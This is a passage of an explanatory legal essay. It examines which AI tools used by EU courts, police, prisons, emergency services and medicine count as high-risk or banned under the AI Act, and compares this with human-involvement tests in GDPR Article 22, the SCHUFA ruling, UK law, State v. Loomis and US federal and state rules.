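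A procedural or preparatory module can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not structure or supply outputs that materially influence the case. Selling the modules under different names or on separate invoices would not be enough, because what matters is how they work together.

### A prosecutor's tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells prosecutors a program that sorts new case files by type, such as theft, assault and fraud, then ranks the files within each type by the strength of the evidence and proposes charges. A prosecutor reads every file, can change any proposal and signs the charging decision. Assume that the program is an AI system and that its purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes evaluating the reliability of evidence.

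Sorting the files can qualify for the filter. If the program takes the type of offence from the police paperwork, it is classifying incoming documents into categories, which Recital 53 gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. Grouping theft files together does not evaluate anyone, even though the files contain a lot of personal data.

The program no longer qualifies for the filter when it ranks the files. The ranking is a judgement about the strength of each case, so it is not a narrow procedural task. It is not preparatory either, because assessing the evidence is part of deciding whether to bring charges. The other two conditions require a completed human assessment, and no prosecutor has made one yet. If the program also uses a suspect's past behaviour to estimate guilt, or evaluates a witness's reliability, it is profiling people, which alone would disqualify it.

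The proposed charges would also rule it out, since they are specific recommendations in individual cases. But removing them would not solve the company's problem, because the ranking would remain.

A program that evaluates evidence to rank a prosecutor's files is still high-risk if the prosecutor reads every file. Careful reading might keep the ranking from distorting decisions, and a prosecutor's office should want it, but the program is still evaluating evidence, not just doing a filing task. If the office later became so busy that prosecutors opened only the files at the top of the list, the program would have far more influence with no change to its code, and its class would stay the same.

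The ranking uses the categories that the sorting software assigns, so the whole program, including the sorting part, is one high-risk system. The company could still sell the sorting software separately to a court registry that only needed to send files to the right department. Its output would not feed into an assessment of the evidence there.

The company could also redesign the program to run after the prosecutor has chosen the charges. It might compare the decision with those in similar cases and show that prosecutors usually brought a lesser charge. This could meet the condition about decision patterns if the program explained the discrepancy and a person reviewed the case properly. It would no longer qualify if it recommended the lesser charge or evaluated the prosecutor's personal characteristics.

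### An exemption that mentions a commander

One example in the draft, about emergency planning, seems to give human confirmation more weight than paragraph 71 does. It falls under point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers emergency calls and the dispatch of first responders. The European Commission finds that the filter applies to the tool and notes that human analysts and a commander confirm its output.

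One can test whether this fits paragraph 71 by asking whether the task would still qualify without the analysts and the commander. For example, a planning tool that collects road closures, weather forecasts and the number of free hospital beds would give general information to people who have yet to make a plan, so it could qualify as preparatory whoever confirmed its output. The commander's role would only help to show how far the tool is from the decision.

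By contrast, a tool that recommended sending three of five crews to a particular district would not be performing a preparatory task, because paragraph 108 excludes specific recommendations. The commander's approval could not change that. If the exemption depended on the approval, the example would contradict the Commission's own reasoning.

The example is therefore consistent with paragraph 71 only if the task is limited enough to qualify without the confirmation. A provider who copied the approval procedure but not the limited task would take a considerable legal risk. The Commission could prevent this misunderstanding by stating in the final version that the confirmation is evidence about the task, not the reason for the exemption.

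### Whether purpose is the right test

One objection to classifying tools by purpose is that some harmless ones will carry heavy duties. Suppose a reoffending score changes 10 of 1,000 decisions, while an unlisted program for drafting official letters changes 200. Only the score is high-risk, although the letter-writing program changes 20 times as many decisions. The company behind the score must prepare detailed technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the rules, affix a CE mark and register the system, as Data Protection Report explains.

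The Act's filter only partly answers this objection. It exempts tools whose tasks leave little room for influence, such as filing software, but not a score that could influence decisions and rarely does. Most scores about people are ineligible anyway because they involve profiling.

This result makes sense because a tool's influence can fade over time and vary from court to court, as it did in Kentucky. A class based on measured influence could therefore differ between two courts that bought the same software, or change when a judge retired. The provider knows the tool's intended purpose from the start, and an authority can check it against documents.

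A score's low influence is not always reassuring either. Judges might ignore a score because it is inaccurate, in which case the provider should be testing its accuracy. The duties also protect the 10 people for whom the score did change the decision, none of whom could easily prove it.

The objection is stronger for tools that the list leaves out, such as the letter-writing program, which might cause real harm and still not be high-risk. To address this, the Act requires the European Commission to review the listed uses every year. The Commission can add uses by a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, if certain conditions are met, and it can also change the conditions of the filter. The law can therefore respond to evidence of influence, but only after that evidence exists and only for a whole category of use.

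### Who checks the exemption

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. Before the tool goes on the market or into service, they must write down its intended purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why it does not profile people. They must also register the tool in an EU database.

The European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement in July 2026, describing it as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but removed two of the items providers had to enter. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The European Commission encourages organisations that buy a tool to check in the database whether its provider has used the filter, but does not describe this as a duty.

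A provider has an interest in concluding that its own product is exempt. Authorities can re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and impose penalties if it misclassified the tool to avoid them. How well this works will depend on how often they check. An authority could challenge a claim that the prosecutor's program only sorted files on the basis of a sales brochure alone, if the brochure promised to put "the strongest cases first", without observing any prosecutors at work.

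### Status and dates

The draft is not binding, but Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), an article by a software vendor, advises providers who depart from the draft to keep a reasoned explanation on file. It also reports that the Commission extended its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission had not adopted them by 20 November, so the wording of paragraphs 70 and 71 could change.

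The law sets application dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III tools and 2 August 2028 for regulated products under Annex I. Legislators postponed the original dates partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, so a further delay to the standards would not automatically postpone the duties.

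If a provider launches a tool before the cut-off date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers the type and model, not each copy, so the provider can keep selling an unchanged version to new customers. The draft guidelines give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but the European Parliament and Council have since replaced it with the later application dates.

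The exception is temporary for tools intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. A police risk tool that went on the market in November 2027 could therefore be used for 32 months after the Annex III duties begin without meeting them. A diagnostic tool launched in July 2028 and intended only for private clinics would have no deadline as long as its design stayed the same.

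This rule gives companies a reason to launch early, and possibly to put off improvements. A provider that discovered its tool was less accurate for some patients might have to redesign it, and a significant redesign would trigger the full set of duties. Adding or removing a human reviewer at the clinic, without changing the tool, would presumably not count as a design change.

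## Which court, police and medical tools are high-risk in the EU

All three tools from the opening examples are likely to be high-risk. The judge's reoffending score and the officer's danger level are law-enforcement uses listed in Annex III. The radiologist's software is high-risk as a medical device, though it is not on that list. All three would keep that status even if the person who signs off checked every output.

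Most of the classifications below come from examples for each area in the European Commission's draft guidelines. Each classification is for an AI system whose provider intends it for the use described. Classifying a use as high-risk does not make it lawful, since a court or police force must still comply with other EU and national law.

### Courts

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI that helps judges and other judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a particular case. The Commission considers help with either activity enough, even though the text joins them with "and". The tool does not have to recommend a decision. For example, a program that reads the facts of a tenancy dispute and selects relevant precedents assists the judge without suggesting who should win.

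In most of the court examples, the classification depends on whether the software only finds material or also interprets it. A program that searches case law for the word "eviction", or for all decisions on family maintenance, is a search engine and falls outside point 8(a). A program that selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case is high-risk. To do that, it has to treat certain facts as making two cases alike, and the parties may disagree about which facts those are.

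Software that drafts judgments is high-risk, even if it only fills in legal templates from structured data for small claims or uncontested payment orders. The provider cannot use the filter to avoid high-risk status, because the draft is too close to the final decision.

Software that sorts new claims into categories such as contract and inheritance cases can qualify for the filter's exemption. It loses the exemption if it also recommends whether the court should admit a claim, unless it only makes technical checks. Later review by court staff does not restore the exemption. An inadmissible claim never gets a hearing on its merits, so this early step can end the claimant's case.

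The same distinction applies to software that assigns cases to judges. It is outside point 8(a) if it considers only the judges' specialisms, workload and holidays. The Commission says it could fall within point 8(a) if it also assesses whether the court has jurisdiction or whether a case needs a panel of judges.

Software that transcribes hearings is also not high-risk, because its purpose is to record what people said. The transcript becomes part of the file, and the Commission accepts that mistakes in it may affect fundamental rights. For example, a missing "not" in a witness's answer could change a verdict. Such errors alone do not turn transcription into legal interpretation, but the software could become high-risk if it also selected the key arguments for the judge.

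Proofreading software probably doesn't assist the judge enough to be on the high-risk list, and the filter would exempt it anyway because it polishes a finished text. The filter can also exempt a tool that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft doesn't address, without suggesting answers. This exemption would not apply if the judge received the questions before writing anything, because there would be no finished human work for the tool to improve.

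The draft is less clear about summaries. Its examples of interpretation include identifying and summarising the relevant legal aspects of a text, which suggests that tools that do this are high-risk. But it also exempts a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results. This may be because the database summarises published decisions for everyone, rather than the file of a pending case. However, a judge could enter the facts of a pending case and get back the decisions that seem most similar. The final guidelines should explain how this differs from selecting precedents.

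Whether point 8(a) covers a tool also depends on its intended users. It does not cover tools intended for the parties' lawyers, because they do not act on the court's behalf. A court-appointed expert can act on the court's behalf, but one hired by a party does not. In a custody dispute, software that helps psychologists assess the facts could therefore be high-risk if its provider intends it for court-appointed experts, but outside point 8(a) if it is intended only for experts working for the parents.

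A good argument for leaving out lawyers' tools is that a lawyer openly argues for one side, the other side can reply, and the judge has to choose between them. The argument is weaker when the judge adopts a lawyer's text. In the Georgia case, the trial judge signed an order that the winning side's lawyer had drafted and that cited nonexistent cases. Under the EU draft, software sold only to lawyers would stay outside point 8(a) even if its text became the court's ruling.

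### Police, prosecutors and prisons

Point 6 covers five uses by law enforcement authorities. The Commission defines these authorities by what they do, so they include prosecutors, probation services and prisons. Criminal courts count as both judicial and law enforcement authorities, which is why a reoffending score in a bail hearing falls under point 6.

Point 6(a) covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and the Commission calls domestic-violence assessment a classic example. It warns that a tool may underestimate the risk and officers may rely on it too much, leaving the victim without protection, as may have happened in some of the VioGén cases. These tools profile people, so the filter cannot exempt them from high-risk status.

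Reoffending scores fall under point 6(d). One of the draft's examples is a score for young suspects whom police have just detained. Officials consider the score alongside other information, and the competent authorities make the final decision, but the Commission still classifies the system as high-risk. It classifies scores that inform parole decisions the same way, along with scores that prisons use, such as RisCanvi in Catalonia.

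Clerical tools that support the same assessment without evaluating the offender can be exempt. Examples are a program that checks whether a probation officer has completed every field of a risk form, and one that collects earlier convictions and reports into a file.

Point 6(c) covers tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. Examples include software that detects deepfakes or forged signatures, or compares a witness's statement with verified facts. It does not cover tools that restore damaged data, enhance images or reconstruct crime scenes, because experts or investigators still have to assess the material.

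The Commission also leaves out software that compares the marks on a bullet with a database to identify the weapon, which it regards as database search. This follows the wording of point 6(c), since the software produces a lead and doesn't assess whether existing evidence is trustworthy. But a supposed match could influence an examiner as the "same person" labels did in the face-matching experiment, where they made people accept weaker resemblance as proof. The consequences for a suspect could be at least as serious as those of a signature check.

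Many tools for finding patterns and flagging content are outside point 6(c) for the same reason. They may link burglaries with similar methods, pick out online advertisements that suggest human trafficking, or sort child abuse images into new material, known material and deepfakes. Such a tool can still be high-risk under another point. Software that looks for suspicious bank transactions is outside point 6(e), which covers profiling in criminal investigations, but it becomes high-risk if it also assesses account holders' personal characteristics.

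### When a police tool is banned

Some crime prediction is illegal in the EU, even if a human approves the result. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans AI that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, well before the high-risk duties begin.

A police force would break this rule if it used software to search a town's population for likely burglars based on age, address, debts and online behaviour. It would still break the rule if an officer reviewed every name but had only the profile to rely on.

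Suppose officers find a man near a burgled house with the stolen goods in his bag. They assess his involvement from those facts and then use software to help. The ban doesn't apply, because the software supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The Commission explains that this exception applies when there is already reasonable suspicion of the person. If the software estimates his risk of reoffending, it is high-risk under point 6(d).

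The human role here therefore affects only whether the tool is banned or high-risk. Approval alone is not enough to avoid the ban, because the officers need facts about the person that do not come from the profile. A detective who merely signs a computer-generated list of names adds no such facts. If the detective has independent evidence against someone on the list, the tool can be lawful under Article 5(1)(d), but the filter cannot make it low-risk because it still profiles people.

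The Commission seems to apply a looser standard in one of the draft's examples, where software suggests suspects in a missing-child case by analysing the movements and past offences of registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood. The Commission classifies this use as high-risk rather than banned because the assessment also uses past crimes and other verifiable facts. But being on the register does not link someone to the disappearance, and it is hard to see how everyone on it could already be under reasonable suspicion. Investigating a possible crime may justify different treatment from predicting a future one, but the Commission does not make that argument in the draft.

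The draft is also inconsistent about scores that use only past crimes. Its summary of point 6(d) includes tools that assess past criminal behaviour, but a later paragraph appears to exclude tools based only on that behaviour. A provider should not rely on the exclusion, because the examples of high-risk tools include a prison score based on an offender's record.

Customs software that flags suspicious shipments can fall outside both the ban and the high-risk class. It may use a shipment's route and contents, along with the importer's previous involvement in smuggling. The Commission considers it outside the ban because it relies on verifiable information and an official decides whether to inspect the goods. It falls outside point 6 because customs officers checking goods are normally doing administrative work and the software assesses the shipment, not because an official reviews the result.

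Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The Act bans police from using it live in publicly accessible places, except where strictly necessary for a few named purposes and with prior authorisation. The Commission does not count an airport's passport-control area as publicly accessible, so the ban does not apply there, but a system used there is still likely to be high-risk. The ban also does not cover later searches of stored images, such as the one that led police to Angela Lipps, but such searches can be high-risk under point 1(a) of Annex III, even if an officer confirms the match.

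### Medical software

Software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients usually becomes high-risk through medical-device law. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is in class IIa or higher if it provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. It is in class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

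Manufacturers of medical devices in class IIa or above need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. This requirement triggers Article 6(1) of the AI Act. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk, including those for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support. Only a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some class I devices, may fall outside the high-risk category.

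Rule 11 refers to information that people use to make decisions, so it applies even when a doctor makes the final decision. Mammogram software in class IIa stays there even if a radiologist signs the report.

Medical devices cannot use the filter either, so the medical rules are stricter for small tasks. Software that extracts names and roles from a court file may be exempt because the task is narrow and procedural. Software that only measures a tumour on a scan also does a narrow task, but if doctors use the measurement to choose a treatment, it would normally need assessment by a notified body and therefore be high-risk.

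The 2026 amendment left this double layer of rules in place for medical devices, although manufacturers had hoped it would be removed. The European Parliament had proposed moving the devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved only machinery there. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so their manufacturers have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as device law.

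In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe objected that it had wanted a single route through device law, and attributed the exemption for industrial AI to sustained German pressure. The industry's complaint about duplication is reasonable, since device law and the AI Act both require risk management and technical documentation. The EU answers in the regulation that the AI Act addresses risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

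The regulation reduces some of the overlap. Manufacturers follow the device law's assessment procedure, which also covers the AI requirements. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already provides equivalent or better protection. These limits do not take a device out of the high-risk class.

Taylor Wessing describes a larger possible change, a December 2025 Commission proposal to make medical device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to these devices only to a limited extent. If legislators adopt it, high-risk status could lose much of its practical effect in medicine before or soon after the duties begin in August 2028.

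### Emergency calls and triage

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers software that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or ranks patients in emergency care. A triage tool that counts as a medical device can also be high-risk under Article 6(1). Point 5(d) therefore matters most for tools that are not medical devices, such as software that orders patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment.

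In one of the draft's examples, software listens to callers waiting in a queue and alerts a call-taker when it detects signs of a life-threatening emergency. The call-taker decides whether to answer that call first. The Commission still classifies the software as high-risk, because the software has already sorted the calls by whether they are life-threatening. A call-taker who is busy with the flagged calls may not discover in time that the software missed a life-threatening one.

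Two tools that help during the call are harder to distinguish. Point 5(d) covers software that listens for keywords and helps the call-taker judge how severe the emergency is, but not software that only transcribes a panicked caller and picks out relevant keywords. The transcription tool doesn't classify the call, but highlighting "chest pain" in a confused transcript may influence the call-taker almost as much as an "urgent" label.

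Software used at the scene of an accident can qualify for the filter's exemption from high-risk status if it only maps the casualties and displays facts such as their body temperature. If it also ranked the casualties by urgency, it would be evaluating the information for triage and would lose the exemption.

The high-risk duties begin eight months earlier for Annex III tools than for regulated products, and the amended Act is unclear about which date applies to a triage tool that qualifies as both. A cautious provider would prepare for the earlier date.

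### What the list leaves out

Software that predicts where crime will happen is outside point 6 if it does not link the prediction to identifiable people. The Commission's example is a forecast of burglary risk in a neighbourhood. A commander may use such a forecast to decide where to send patrols, and that decision affects which residents are more likely to meet the police.

One argument for this exclusion is that the software does not judge individuals. A forecast for a district does not give an officer a reason to suspect a particular resident. Maps can also show where help is needed. If the list covered every prediction about a place, it could impose the same duties on a tool for finding dangerous road junctions as on one that scores suspects.

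The case against it is that people live in those places, so a forecast for a single apartment building comes close to a prediction about its residents, and a neighbourhood can stand in for income or ethnicity. Patrols can also make a wrong forecast look right. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, but software relying on old records sends 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second. If each patrol records one offence, the new records will show 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second, which seems to confirm the forecast. The problem is smaller for burglary, because victims often report it whether or not a patrol is nearby.

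A commander's approval is a weak safeguard against this, because the records the commander would use to check the forecast come from the same patrols. According to the Commission, point 6 mainly covers AI that police apply directly to people or that can materially influence decisions. Place-based forecasts are not applied directly to people, but they seem to materially influence decisions if they determine where patrols go.

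The exclusion is harder to defend for cameras that detect unusual movements, such as running, raised arms or a fighting stance. These systems are generally outside point 6 if they do not identify anyone, but an officer who receives an alert can approach the person on the screen without knowing their name. One argument for the exclusion is that the officer can watch the footage and see whether the person is fighting or dancing, which is easier than checking a risk score. This only helps if the officer has time to look before acting.

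Hospital software that estimates healing time to manage rooms and beds is outside point 5(d). This makes sense if the hospital uses the estimate only to plan how many beds it will need. If managers start treating the estimate as a target for sending patients home, it could affect care as the families suing UnitedHealth allege nH Predict did. The software's intended purpose would still be bed management unless the provider promoted the other use.

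The Commission could clarify some of these boundaries in the final guidelines, but it cannot use them to add place-based prediction. The relevant parts of point 6 refer to natural persons, so a map of burglary risk would need a new entry in Annex III. The evidence about rankings is a good argument for adding forecasts that direct patrols to small areas, while leaving out general crime statistics and road-safety maps.

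In the table, "exempt" means a tool is on the list but can use the filter, and "outside" means the relevant entry does not cover it.

| Tool | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting judgments | High-risk | Helps apply the law to the facts |
| Selecting precedents from the facts of a case | High-risk | Interprets facts and law |
| Recommending whether to admit a claim | High-risk, even with staff review | Assesses the claim itself |
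| Sorting claims by type | Exempt | Narrow or preparatory task |
| Transcription and keyword search in court | Outside | Records or finds material |
| Proofreading judgments | Outside or exempt | Leaves the content unchanged |
| Tools for the parties' lawyers | Outside | Lawyers do not act for the court |
| Domestic-violence risk score | High-risk | Assesses a possible victim |
| Reoffending score after arrest or conviction | High-risk | Assesses a person, with facts linking them to a crime |
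| Predicting crime solely from a profile or personality | Banned | No verifiable facts linking the person to a crime |
| Checking whether evidence is genuine | High-risk | Evaluates its reliability |
| Linking similar crimes or flagging online content | Often outside | Does not evaluate evidence or profile a person |
| Predicting where crime will happen | Outside | Assesses a place |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Identifies people remotely |
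| Diagnostic or treatment software | Usually high-risk, with no filter | Device law requires third-party assessment |
| Ranking emergency calls or patients | High-risk | Sets priorities for urgent help |
| Scheduling medical appointments | Outside point 5(d) | Does not set emergency priorities |

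## Laws that ask how much the human decides

The EU AI Act classifies a tool by its purpose, but many other laws depend on what the person does with its output. Under some, the test is whether a decision rests "solely" on automated processing. Under others, it is whether a score was "determinative", whether it was a "principal basis" for the decision, or whether the technology "substantially replaces" the person. A judge's use of a reoffending score can therefore pass one of these tests and fail another.

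### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

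Europe's data protection authorities have long said in their guidelines that token human involvement does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a bank cannot avoid the article just by having an employee approve every refusal its software proposes. Wilson and colleagues think the vast majority of AI deployments fall outside the article because a human is involved, and that the people affected may learn very little about those decisions.

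The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and remove entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

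Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused loans to applicants with insufficient scores in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating it is itself an automated decision. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions, even though the lender was the one that refused the loan.

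The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be merely preparatory and fall outside Article 22. OQ could not then demand the extra information that comes with Article 22 from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision. The bank could not supply it either, because banks generally do not know how the agency calculates its scores.

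Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the CJEU's conclusion depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The court did not specify how often a refusal must follow a low score, and another court could reach a different result about the same score if lenders used it differently.

An overall override rate can also suggest active human judgement when a bank almost always refuses applicants with low scores. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with low scores. It refuses 196 of those 200, and for other reasons it also refuses 160 of the 800 applicants with adequate scores. The bank has departed from the score in 164 cases, an override rate of about 16%, even though it refused 98% of applicants with low scores. The CJEU looked at what happens after a low score, which is the right thing to examine for an applicant who received one.

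Even 98% agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the score influenced the bank, which might have refused the same people because of their incomes. The Wiesbaden court dealt with this partly by finding that the score normally determines whether and how a lender will contract with someone. The test can also miss real influence. Kentucky's bail recommendation changed many outcomes, but judges departed from it too often to have followed it "in almost all cases".

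A later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), settled what a person can ask for once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a mathematical formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. Such an explanation does not show how the score affected the person who signed off on the decision.

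### The proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under its wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a significant decision could rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the same three exceptions applies. An automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

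EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition into a conditional permission. "Prohibited unless" and "allowed only if" cover the same cases if the exceptions are the same, although the new wording may encourage courts to read the exceptions more generously. The addition about contracts would probably matter more. At present, a rejected customer can argue that automation was not necessary because an employee could have handled the application.

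The member states, which negotiate through the Council, have been less enthusiastic. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that a May draft kept a broader rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" wording and moved the point about contracts to an explanatory recital. It also asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, to specify criteria for decisions based on profiling. Barczentewicz, who favours the Commission's version, argues that this gives regulators too much power.

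The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 24 November. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording. The Commission's version also keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle how much human involvement is enough.

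The judge's reoffending score normally comes under a different EU law, Directive 2016/680, which governs personal data that authorities use to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. The Council's draft leaves any matching changes to the directive for later. Article 11 of the directive similarly prohibits solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A defendant could argue that SCHUFA's reasoning applies there too. But a court service that calculates the score itself can also explain it, so the gap that worried the CJEU would be smaller.

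### "Meaningful" involvement in the United Kingdom

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The rule has been in force since February 2026, with a parallel version for the police and other criminal justice bodies.

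The judge's score is profiling, so a sentence that followed it closely would need good evidence of the judge's own contribution. The Act does not specify what that evidence should be, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human input. Wilson and colleagues note that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, insists on such input, but that academic papers, sales material and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve it. The regulator's guidance on AI, most of which predates the Act, gives some explanation of "meaningful". It says reviewers should weigh the recommendation against other information, be able to reject it, and not apply it routinely.

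The Act also made automation easier by allowing organisations to make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. The rules are stricter when a decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations therefore have less to lose by admitting that a decision was automated, and might be less tempted to pretend that a person reviewed it.

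### A score that is not "determinative"

The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is State v. Loomis, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

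The court allowed the use of COMPAS, with limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may help the judge decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies suggest the tool may disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.

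This is close to asking the causal question directly, since a factor is determinative if the result would have been different without it. In Loomis's case, the judge answered that question himself, explaining afterwards that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his view and would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but people are bad at judging how much they rely on software, as the simulated flights with false fire warnings showed.

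A list of other reasons also doesn't prove much. Most files with a "high" score contain earlier convictions, because those convictions helped to produce the score. A judge who cites both the score and the criminal record may be counting the same facts twice, and a judge who relied entirely on the score could still cite the record as an independent reason. The requirement is useful on appeal because it gives the defendant reasons to attack, but it is a much weaker way of finding out what influenced the judge.

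Loomis binds only Wisconsin's courts. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Tests for American agencies and businesses

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should manage AI. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on matters such as civil rights or safety. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. If it is, the agency must provide human oversight, test the AI before using it, complete an impact assessment and monitor the AI.

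The memorandum does not apply to state courts, but it could cover a score that the federal prison service uses. The score would not have to be the only or main basis for a decision, since "a principal basis" allows for several. A prison official's signature would therefore not help the agency avoid the duties. The agency's better argument would be that the score was a minor factor among many, which raises the same problem of proof as Loomis.

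California's privacy regulator chose a narrower test for businesses. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, the person must:

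- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

An employee who clicks "approve" without reading fails this test, so the rules still cover the technology. Reading every file could be enough to pass, even if the employee then accepts every recommendation. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 rental applications, and an employee with the right training and authority spends ten minutes on each and refuses them all. The software may have determined many of those refusals, but it has not "substantially replaced" the employee in the legal sense. An earlier draft would have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped that wording before adopting the rules, which made compliance cheaper for businesses but left fewer people protected.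 The rules cover decisions on matters such as housing, jobs and loans, but not a judge's sentence.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, covers AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. A factor is substantial if it assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. Capability is much easier to show than actual influence, because a score that a judge could follow is capable of altering the outcome even if the judge ignores it. Businesses opposed the act partly because of its breadth, and the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 while debate continued about replacing it. The 2024 wording is therefore useful as an example of a broad test but not as a guide to a company's current duties in Colorado.

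### Software whose reasons a doctor can check

Since 2016, a US federal statute has excluded some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software must be intended to support health professionals rather than patients, and to let those professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so the mammogram software from the opening examples would remain a device however carefully the radiologist checked it.

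This test depends on the provider's intention and the software's design, including whether the software shows the reasons for its advice. Whether a doctor reads those reasons does not affect the exemption. The test is therefore easy to apply before a product goes on sale, but it establishes only that doctors can check the advice, not that they do. In the experiments with clinicians, explanations did not clearly protect against bad advice.

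The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interpreted the exemption strictly in 2022. It expected exempt software to offer the doctor a list of options, not one specific answer. It also considered software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, unsuitable for exemption, because the doctor would have no time to review the basis for its recommendation.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its rule on software that gives a single recommendation. It no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes the incentive to add bad options to a list just to keep the exemption. But a doctor only has to agree with a single recommendation, rather than choose from a list, so the change also allows more influential software onto the market without FDA review. It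 relies heavily on the provider being right that only one option is appropriate.

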